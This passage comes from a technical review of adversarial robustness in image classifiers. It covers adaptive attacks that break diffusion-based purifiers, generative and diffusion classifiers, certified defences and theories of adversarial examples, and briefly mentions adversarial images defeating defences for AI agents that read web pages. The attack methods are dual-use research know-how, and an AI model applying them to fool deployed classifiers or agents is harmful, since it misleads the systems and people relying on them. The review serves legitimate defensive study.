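Treating the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged had broken PixelDefend, but it was even less effective against DiffPure, leaving it with 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a convincing reason. Blurring and compression change a clean image little, so the shortcut gives nearly the right gradient. A diffusion purifier alters even clean images considerably, so the shortcut gives a poor gradient and the failed attack makes the defence look secure.

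The shortcut attack gave misleading results for a variant called GDMP, which steers the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. Under that attack, GDMP scored about 75% with or without this guidance. Under an attack with better gradients, it scored 38.44% without guidance and 24.06% or 6.88% with it, depending on the measure of similarity. Keeping the result close to an adversarial image presumably preserves some of the attack.

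With better gradients, randomness also appears to help less. At the noise level that Nie and colleagues used, Lee and Kim found 44.77% accuracy with fresh noise during denoising and 37.15% without it. That gap is under 8 points, compared with 31 in the original test. With twice as many noising steps, the version without fresh noise was slightly more accurate. Much of the original gap probably arose because the attack didn't handle randomness well.

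### One lucky purification

DiffPure gives a different output each time, so an adversarial image that fails to fool it in one test may fool it in the next. Suppose an image fools the system on 10% of purifications. It will usually fail in a single test, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a $1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that earlier tests did not account for this risk.

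Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected the testing procedure and several errors in earlier gradient calculations. In some programs, rounding made the attack compute gradients at slightly different time steps from those the purifier had used. Others averaged too few random purifications. They tested DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with a WideResNet-70-16 as the classifier, using AutoAttack's gradient-based attack with exact gradients. DiffPure purified each image ten times. Its accuracy under attack was 17.19% if a single error counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% if the label was decided by a vote among the ten results. Clean accuracy was about 90% under both rules, so errors in purifying unattacked images don't explain the low figures.

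The right figure depends on the use. A spammer can keep trying until a message gets through, so the lower figure applies to spam filtering. A system that can run ten purifications per image can vote on the results. But even the 39% is far below the 66% that an adversarially trained network of the same design reached in 2021, and a stronger attack could reduce it further.

Kassis and colleagues also proved that following the classifier's gradient back through a diffusion purifier in effect steers the purifier's denoising network, which has weaknesses of its own, towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They believe this refutes the main argument for diffusion purifiers. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't determine how large a change the attacker needs, so it can't show by itself that purification is useless. The theorem formalises what Gu and Rigazio saw in 2014 when they attacked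 their cleaner and classifier as one network.

MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell the most. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. This guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. The published attack therefore had no useful direction to follow, and the reported accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing calculation included, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% when any single error counted as a failure.

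Kassis and colleagues then dropped the usual pixel limit and tried smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which are harder for noise to hide. They used a measure of perceptual similarity to keep the images close to the originals. Even with voting, DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These results aren't comparable with those at 8/255, because the attacker works under a different kind of limit. They also aren't evidence in favour of adversarial training, since accuracy was only 0.78% with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure.

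### How the purifiers compare with the autoencoder of 2014

| Purifier | Model that cleans the image | First result | Result under a later or stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Rigazio, 2014 | Autoencoder trained on adversarial digits | 97–98% of old adversarial examples classified correctly | Fooled by changes 42–60% smaller than without the cleaner |
| MagNet | Autoencoders trained without attacks | Over 99% of examples stopped on MNIST | Fooled by slightly larger changes |
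| PixelDefend | PixelCNN | 46% on CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | GAN | Unlimited attack fooled at most 30% of MNIST images | 55%, or 0% if the search were perfect |
| DiffPure | Diffusion model | 71% on CIFAR-10 | 39% by vote of ten, 17% if any error counts |

Better generative models improved purification. The 2014 cleaner made its networks easier to fool, while DiffPure makes an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, considerably harder to fool. But purification still makes an already robust classifier easier to fool. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training work well together, whereas Lee and Kim found the opposite with their stronger attack. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier and 52.97% when the purifier added more noise.

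Researchers also disagree about whether these models purify at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who can predict the random noise, and attributes the defence's robustness to randomness that hides the best direction of attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise reports that purifiers rarely restore the original response and mostly smooth the attack away. Randomness is a legitimate defence if the attacker can't predict it, but it protects much less against someone who can try repeatedly.

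Researchers still claim progress with newer purifiers. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, add more noise before and during denoising, and report 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255. They call this a record, but it seems to be a record only for purifiers, since RobustBench lists an adversarially trained network with 59.68% at the same budget. They also used AutoAttack, which had overestimated DiffPure's robustness. Wesego and Rooshenas combine denoisers at several noise levels, taking the overall structure from high noise and the details from low noise. In their tests, they backpropagate through the whole procedure, including its inner optimisation, and warn that leaving this out can severely inflate the results. That makes their tests better than most, although outside attackers have found flaws in many careful evaluations.

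Simple methods of cleaning inputs work no better than they did in 2014. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did.

### Choosing the class that best explains the image

Without a separate cleaning step, a generative classifier estimates how likely the image is under each class and picks the class with the highest likelihood. The Boltzmann machine of 2014 worked on this principle too, but its accuracy under attack was close to zero.

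Schott, Rauber and colleagues had much more success in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). Their method, analysis by synthesis, trains a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the best reconstruction from each model and compares how well they fit. Put simply, the fit is the L2 distance between the image and the reconstruction. This comparison gives the method a built-in protection that ordinary classifiers lack. Suppose the closest 3 is at a distance of 4 and the closest 7 at a distance of 6. A change of length $r$ can lengthen the first distance and shorten the second by at most $r$ each, so the attacker needs a change of at least 1 to make the 7 fit better.

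Schott and colleagues tested the model with many kinds of attack, including one designed for it. The median L2 change needed to fool it was about 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the PGD-trained MNIST network. Many of the successful adversarial examples looked to people like something between two digits. The basic model was weak against large L∞ changes. It did well against them when it first rounded the pixels to black or white, but rounding helps only on images like MNIST's.

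In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether the approach extends to photographs. They trained robust generative classifiers on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the robustness disappeared completely. They also proved that even a nearly perfect generative classifier isn't guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs.

They traced the failure to the training objective. A good likelihood model of that period needed about 3 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or over 9,000 bits in total. Knowing which of the ten classes the image belongs to can reduce that total by at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A model can therefore score very well by getting textures right while almost ignoring the label. Goodfellow made a similar argument in 2016, that two models can have the same $p(x)$ but predict different classes.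 One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 was a generative classifier, which supports the negative result.

Diffusion models brought the idea back. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes their use as robust classifiers alongside purification. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image and asks the network to predict that noise once for each possible label. It chooses the label that gives the smallest average error:

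$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\eta-\eta_\theta(x_t,t,y)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise $\eta$ at level $t$, $\eta_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise, and $w_t$ weights the noise levels. The error approximates how unlikely the image is under the class, so the method again applies Bayes' rule, but with a much better model.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, reported 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under adaptive attacks. Their system moves the image towards a higher likelihood before classifying it. If the figure is right, generative classifiers are competitive with the best adversarial training. But it comes from the team's own attacks on a long, random computation, as did DiffPure's 70.64%, which turned out to be much too high.

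#### What can be proved

Proofs avoid this problem. In randomised smoothing, a system classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all noisy copies gets that label, no change with an L2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=98\%$, $R$ is 0.51. The guarantee holds for every attack and doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier's gradients. Gu and Rigazio had already averaged predictions over 20 noisy copies in 2014, but their networks handled noisy images badly, and they had no such theorem.

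A diffusion model can remove the noise from each copy before classification. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) combined one with an ordinary classifier in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* and proved 71% accuracy on ImageNet for L2 changes up to 0.5. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion classifier and certified over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes up to 0.25 and over 70% for changes up to 0.5.

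These are the most trustworthy results for generative models, but they cover only small changes. An attacker who moves every pixel by 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, makes an L2 change of 1.74. Kassis and colleagues also object that certification can take thousands of random samples per image, which is too slow for most uses.

### Pretraining

Later experiments tested pretraining directly, which the papers of 2014 had not done, but the term "pretraining" covers several procedures with very different results. A network may first learn from another labelled dataset or without labels, for instance by predicting one part or version of an image from another (self-supervised pretraining). In adversarial pretraining, it also learns to resist attacks during this first stage.

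Ordinary self-supervised pretraining alone does not appear to improve robustness. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then fine-tuned it with labels. Its accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 was 0.17%, compared with 0.31% without pretraining. This is close to the experiment that was missing in 2014, although it covers only one method on a small dataset.

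Pretraining on much more data doesn't change the conclusion. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, but Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust CLIP* that an attacker with a budget of only 2/255 reduces its ImageNet accuracy to about zero. But in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) used adversarial fine-tuning to raise CLIP's accuracy under small attacks by an average of 31 points over 16 datasets.

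Pretraining can improve adversarial training. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a small-image version of ImageNet, then on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, with almost no change on clean images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was later measured at 54.92%, so most of the gain was real. The extra images may account for much of the gain, since additional data also produced most of the later progress on CIFAR-10.

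Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) combined adversarial training with self-supervised tasks in *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning*. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.83 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points compared with adversarial training from random weights. Combining several pretraining tasks added another 3.59 points of robust accuracy. The gains are useful, but in both studies most of the robustness still comes from adversarial training.

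#### A claim of robustness without attacks in training

Habibi and colleagues say they can do without adversarial training if they also change the network. Each unit in their network is an arrow that can rotate. At every step, neighbouring arrows and the image pull it in a new direction, so a disturbance in a few units may fade as their neighbours pull them back. The team pretrained this network on the view-prediction task and fine-tuned it on labelled CIFAR-10 images.

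Accuracy was 76.63% at 8/255, averaged over five trained networks, and 86.81% on clean images. With the rotating units alone, accuracy at 8/255 was 64.98%, so pretraining added almost 12 points to this network, although it had done nothing for the ResNet-50. Training took about 1/360 of the computation used for Bartoldson and colleagues' record network.

If the robustness is real, this would be the best evidence yet for pretraining as a defence, but the tests don't establish that it is. Because the arrows start in random directions, Habibi and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 draws and used the version of AutoAttack for random defences, which contains only two attacks, both based on gradients. They compared their result with AutoAttack figures of 71.29% for DiffPure and 70.47% for Lee and Kim's improved purifier, but Lee and Kim's PGD attack had already reduced these to 51.13% and 55.82%.

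In a transfer test by Habibi and colleagues, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the new network's accuracy to 70.59%, well below the 76.63% left by the white-box attack. This is a classic sign of gradient masking. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower accuracy further. They also note that accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and that an attack without gradients was less effective than AutoAttack. Both results are evidence against gradient masking, but neither explains why the transferred examples lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did.

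The robustness is also fragile. Letting the arrows rotate in four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced accuracy under attack to 0.03%. Two additional runs with identical stated settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows force neighbouring units to agree. Another possibility is that the two-dimensional version's gradients are hard for attacks to follow. They also trained a version without random starts, which scored 76.81%. An easy next test would be to run all four standard AutoAttack attacks on it, followed by an attack designed for the rotating units.

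### What remains of the hypothesis

The broad hypothesis of 2014 was that a model of how images are distributed would protect a classifier by itself. On photographs, it has failed for pretraining and for most generative classifiers. Purification with a diffusion model gives real but partial protection against small pixel changes, but it requires a lot of computation and protects less than adversarial training. The diffusion classifier's 75.67% is the main result that could still support the broad hypothesis, if it holds up under independent attacks.

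In a narrower role, a good denoiser helps provably protect a classifier against small L2 changes. The defence adds random noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes a vote. Generative models are also a valuable source of training images, but the protection then comes from adversarial training.

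## What theory says about why the remedies fell short

Researchers chose the remedies of 2014 partly by guessing at the cause of adversarial examples, and their guesses differed. Theorists have since proposed several more causes. A good theory has to explain why cleaning, averaging and generative training mostly failed, while training on strong adversarial examples partly worked.

### Pockets

The networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested classified new images well, so inputs that fool them must be very improbable. Yet their attack found such an input next to every image. To explain this apparent contradiction, they suggested that adversarial examples resemble the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the real line is almost never rational, but every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They called the places where adversarial examples lie "pockets" and said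 they didn't know how common these are.

Experiments contradicted the idea that the pockets are tiny. If they were, a small random change would usually move an image out of one, and two separately trained networks would seldom share one. Gu and Rigazio found that adding noise restored the correct label for only a minority of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. They also found that when a maxout network and an RBF network both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong digit 54.3% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from picking at random among the nine wrong digits.

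In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) propose a milder version of the idea. They suggest that a network approaches the right answer at every point as training data grow, but much more slowly at some points than at others. They illustrate this with polynomials fitted to two training points. One family gives a curve that changes sign once between the points, while another fits both points equally well but oscillates between them. Uneven convergence would explain why it helps to train on the worst points an attack can find. Barati and colleagues concede that it doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between different architectures.

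### Many small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, because designers choose units that are easy to train. They also argued that when a linear unit has many inputs, small changes to those inputs can add up to a large change in its output.

The second premise is simple arithmetic. A linear unit computes $w^\top x$, so a change $\eta$ to the input shifts its output by $w^\top\eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, each of the $n$ terms in this sum is at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The attacker reaches all these limits at once by choosing $\eta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$:

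$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|=\varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. An MNIST image has $n=784$ pixels. With $m=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, changing one pixel shifts the output by only about 0.005, but changing all of them shifts it by 3.9. That is enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 95% to 27%.

This sum is also the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in the adversarial loss of a two-class linear classifier, which we compared with weight decay earlier. Such a classifier withstands every permitted attack on an image if the score of the correct class, $y(w^\top x+b)$, exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For the four-pixel classifier, the score is 0.5 and $\|w\|_1$ is 8, so the minimum distortion is $0.5/8 = 0.0625$, as found earlier.

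This condition also exposes a gap in the argument, because the shift matters only relative to the score. Suppose we double the width and height of every picture and spread the same pattern of weights over the new pixels. The attacker's shift and the ordinary score both become four times as large, so the picture is no easier to attack. According to Barati and colleagues, Tanay and Griffin found in 2016 that the problem doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, and built a linear classifier without adversarial examples.

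#### Are networks really that linear?

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the first premise. Most image classifiers consist of linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every point at which a straight line between two images passes from one piece to the next. The line between an image and its FGSM copy crossed many pieces, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, implies that both lie on the same piece. On one of their two datasets, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction over the same distance, though for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more than the random direction did.

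Many small pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so they checked this too. On average, the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250%. They concluded that the explanation's basic assumption was false.

They refuted the strict version, but FGSM can succeed without exact linearity as long as enough of the gradient's signs stay useful along the step. In 2014 it fooled an ordinary maxout network on 89.4% of digits.

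They also found that networks trained to be robust had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines, which is harder to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Near their training images, robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise protected one-step training by forcing the gradient to stay consistent around each image, which makes the network more linear there. A steep response makes a network vulnerable, whether or not the response is linear. The combined effect of many tiny pixel changes still explains how the output can change a lot, but it doesn't explain why training produces such steep responses.

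### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, looked for the cause in the size of the training set. In their main example, each class is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The clouds are centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to about $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is then enough to learn a classifier with an error below 1%. For robustness to changes of size $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, the number $n$ of examples needed satisfies

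$$\frac{c}{\log d}\le\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\le c',$$

with constants $c$ and $c'$. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner who sees one example uses it as the weights. In each coordinate the noise is five times as large as the signal, but over 10,000 coordinates the signal adds up while the noise mostly cancels. The average score is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

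Noise in the weights helps an attacker, because every noisy weight adds to $\|w\|_1$, which here is about 40,700. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attack lowers the score by 20,350 and flips nearly every answer. If the learner averages ten examples, $\|w\|_1$ falls to about 15,100. The attack then lowers the score by only 7,500, and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

The proof also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. Given the training examples, a single change for each class defeats every learning method, because it exploits what the examples leave unknown about $\theta$.

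Schmidt and colleagues found signs of the same problem on CIFAR-10, where a PGD-trained network correctly classified almost all its training images under attack but only 47% of test images. This explanation implied that more data would help, and additional photographs later raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost nine points. However, algorithms may matter as much as data. Synthetic images also help, even when their generator was trained only on the 50,000 original photographs. The generator had no other source of data, so those photographs must have held more information about robust classification than earlier methods extracted. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) add network size as another requirement, since theory suggests that a smoother classifier needs more parameters.

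A bigger problem with blaming a shortage of data is that most of the experiments of 2014 used MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model of the data in which every coordinate is 1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. In this model, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate needs only one training example to become robust to any $\varepsilon<1$. In their experiments, a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. PGD training later reached about 89% robust accuracy using the same 60,000 digits that were available in 2014. A shortage of data can therefore help explain weak results on photographs, but not why the early remedies failed on digits.

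### Accurate but fragile features

Gu and Rigazio attacked several architectures with much the same success, and concluded that the networks' vulnerability depended more on the training procedure and objective than on their layout. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent a robust function, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one.

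In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) turned this into a model simple enough to solve. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of the $d$ other features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Let $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. One of the weak features alone predicts the label with 51.2% accuracy. But their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the average rather than the first feature. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the average to $-0.03y$, which reduces its accuracy to 0.13%. An attack this small doesn't change the sign of the first feature, so a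 classifier that uses only that feature keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attacker.

No classifier can have both advantages. The first feature disagrees with the average in 5% of ordinary inputs, and the average is almost always right in those cases. A classifier with a total error of 1% can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of them. When an attacker moves the weak features of an input whose first feature is correct, the classifier can't distinguish the result from one of these ordinary disagreements, so it follows the first feature at most a fifth of the time here too. Such inputs make up 95% of the attacked ones, so robust accuracy is at most $0.95\times\tfrac15=19\%$. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%.

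*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker's budget in this model is large enough to change the features into those of the other class, so the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, an attacked input whose weak features average $-0.03$ is about 66 million times more likely under the label −1, judging by those features alone. The first feature can offset this by a factor of only 19, so an ideal observer would agree with the fooled classifier. The model is therefore relevant to images only if they contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice.

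#### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found strong evidence of such patterns. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class at random and changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image as the target class. To a person, the labels in the new training set look wrong, with pictures of dogs labelled as ships or frogs.

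A new network trained only on this set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test images, where guessing gives 10%. A harder version gave all the images in each class the same wrong label, so that everything a person can see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong label. A network trained on that version still classified 43.7% correctly. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

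The only useful link between images and labels was the attacker's small change, so that change must contain patterns that also occur in real frogs and ships. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, since networks trained on similar data will learn the same patterns. Of five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. One weakness of the experiment is that the changes may also contain traces of the features people do see. Gabriel Goh measured this for the random version of the experiment and found only a small effect.

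But not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a network to classify. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these adversarial bugs and try to measure how common they are. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. If the copies respond to an adversarial example almost as they did to the original image, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of one network. If their responses shift as much as they would between two real images of different classes, the attack has probably changed features.

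On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, weak attacks on ordinary networks often exploited bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed features. The two kinds of adversarial example also respond differently to the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes common in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas examples built not to transfer reverted to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The measure is partly circular, because it defines a feature by transfer between similar networks, which might share a bug. But the division fits the mixed results of 2014, when blurring corrected about half of the examples with the smallest adversarial changes, while averaging twelve networks hardly helped against large changes.

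Another of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments gives the fragile-feature theory weaker support. They used an adversarially trained network to build images that should contain only robust features, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network became fairly robust, which suggested that fragility came from the data and not the training method. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that these images still contain fragile features. At the usual budget, nobody has yet shown that cleaning up the training data can replace adversarial training.

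### Does an accurate and robust classifier exist?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that the trade-off is inherent in real images. They measured the L∞ distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031, which is less than half of either distance. The same held for MNIST and, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy pictures, for two other datasets.

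They then proved that such a gap is enough. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and let $X_i$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$. The classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}(x,X_i)$$

chooses the class whose nearest member is closest. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. The classifier is therefore always right, with or without an attack. The model of Tsipras and colleagues escapes this result because its Gaussian features have no limits, so the two classes overlap.

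The proof is correct, but it gives little help in finding such a classifier. It assumes we know every possible image of every class, whereas a real learner has a finite sample. Separation in the L∞ norm is also a weak condition. Two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 values, even if both show frogs.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist but be very hard to learn from examples. It constructs a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple method can learn from examples to classify clean data perfectly, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family. This happens because one feature is enough to predict the label but is easy to attack, while the robust features follow a rule that the examples don't reveal.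 Since the result is an average over all the tasks, a learner with good prior knowledge of the right rule could do better.

Yang and colleagues accept that learning is the hard part. The robust CIFAR-10 networks they trained had robust accuracies 36 to 50 points lower on test images than on training images. Adding dropout to a TRADES network cut this gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points and raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, without reducing accuracy on clean images. The leaderboards also support their view, as robust networks now sacrifice less clean accuracy than earlier ones did. If the trade-off in CIFAR-10 were as severe as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, recent networks couldn't have improved both clean and robust accuracy at once.

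### Impossibility and hardness

Some theorists argue that geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Their starting point is a fact about Gaussian data in many dimensions. If a classifier errs on a set of inputs with probability $q$, then the inputs within L2 distance $r$ of that set have a probability of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+r\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. For an error rate of 1% and $r=3$, this is 75%. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical input has a length of about 55, so three quarters of all inputs lie within about 5% of their own length of a mistake.

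Images aren't Gaussian, so a proof about them needs another assumption. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumed in 2018 that a generator produces images from hidden variables, and derived limits on robustness that apply to any classifier. Schmidt and colleagues object that these limits would also apply to human vision, although people easily recognise most adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues cite other calculations showing no unavoidable error on standard datasets at the usual perturbation budgets. The geometric results hold for data that meet their assumptions, but there is little evidence that they limit today's classifiers at those budgets.

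Computation might be the obstacle instead. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, who constructed a task in which an accurate classifier is easy to find but a robust one takes far more computation. Their proof covers only methods that learn from statistical averages over the data, and they designed the task to be hard. We don't know whether recognising photographs is a task of this kind.

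### Guarantees

Szegedy and colleagues proposed the earliest guarantee for deep networks in the same paper that named adversarial examples. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing its input by a distance $r$ never changes its output by more than $Lr$. For a layer of rectified units, $L_k$ is at most the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input. A network of $K$ layers therefore satisfies

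$$\|\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)\|\le\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K}L_k\Big)\|r\|.$$

Multiplying the limits on how much each layer can amplify a change gives a limit for the whole network. If this product is small, no small change to the input can alter the answer. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports limits of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for AlexNet's eight layers, which multiply to about 793,000. If the top class leads the next by 10 points, the guarantee covers only changes with an L2 length below $10/(\sqrt2\times793{,}000)$, or about 0.000009. On a 0-to-1 scale, changing one pixel value by the smallest step in an 8-bit image is about 440 times as large.

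The bound is loose because it assumes that each layer amplifies most the direction that the previous layer amplified most. If one layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of their constants is 100, but together they return their input unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist. They suggested penalising each layer's constant in training, which is close to what Gu and Rigazio did with their contractive penalty a year later.

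Experiments by Yang and colleagues show why a smooth response isn't enough. They estimated how steeply networks respond within the attacker's budget around each CIFAR-10 test image, and got 426 for an ordinary network and 26 for a PGD-trained one. A modern penalty on the input gradient lowered the steepness to 29, but that network's robust accuracy was only 21.3%, compared with 43.5% for the PGD-trained network. To be robust, a network must also score the correct class well above the others, and penalizing the slope tends to shrink that lead along with the slope.

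Randomised smoothing gives a much tighter guarantee by measuring how the classifier votes on noisy copies of the actual image. Suppose a share $p$ of all copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gets label A. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the region labelled A has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Even then, the share that gets label A is still at least

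$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\Big).$$

This stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the radius given earlier. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=98\%$, a move of 0.3 leaves A with at least 80% of the vote, so A still wins. In practice the system estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence.

The certified results with diffusion models described earlier cover L2 changes of up to 0.5, which is little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel. In a photograph with 150,000 values, an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step.

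### The 2014 remedies in the fragile-feature model

The model of Tsipras and colleagues is simple enough to try the old remedies on it, using the numbers above.

Training with random noise barely helps. Adding 0.06 or −0.06 at random to each weak feature increases the standard deviation of their average by less than 0.2%, so the learner still relies on the average. Combining several networks doesn't help either, because each relies on the same average.

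Even a perfect generative model does no better. Applying Bayes' rule to the true distribution gives the most accurate classifier possible, but Tsipras and colleagues note that this classifier is not robust. Checking for inputs with low probability would not reveal the attack either, because an attacked input looks like an ordinary member of the other class whose first feature is wrong, as it is for one member in twenty. A perfect cleaning stage would leave the input unchanged or "correct" the first feature, the only one that still gave the right answer.

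The contractive penalty could even make things worse here. It measures sensitivity in the L2 norm, where the average of the weak features looks safer than the first feature because typical inputs are 3 units from the decision boundary instead of 1. In the L∞ norm, typical inputs are only 0.03 units from the boundary when the classifier uses the average, compared with 1 unit when it uses the first feature.

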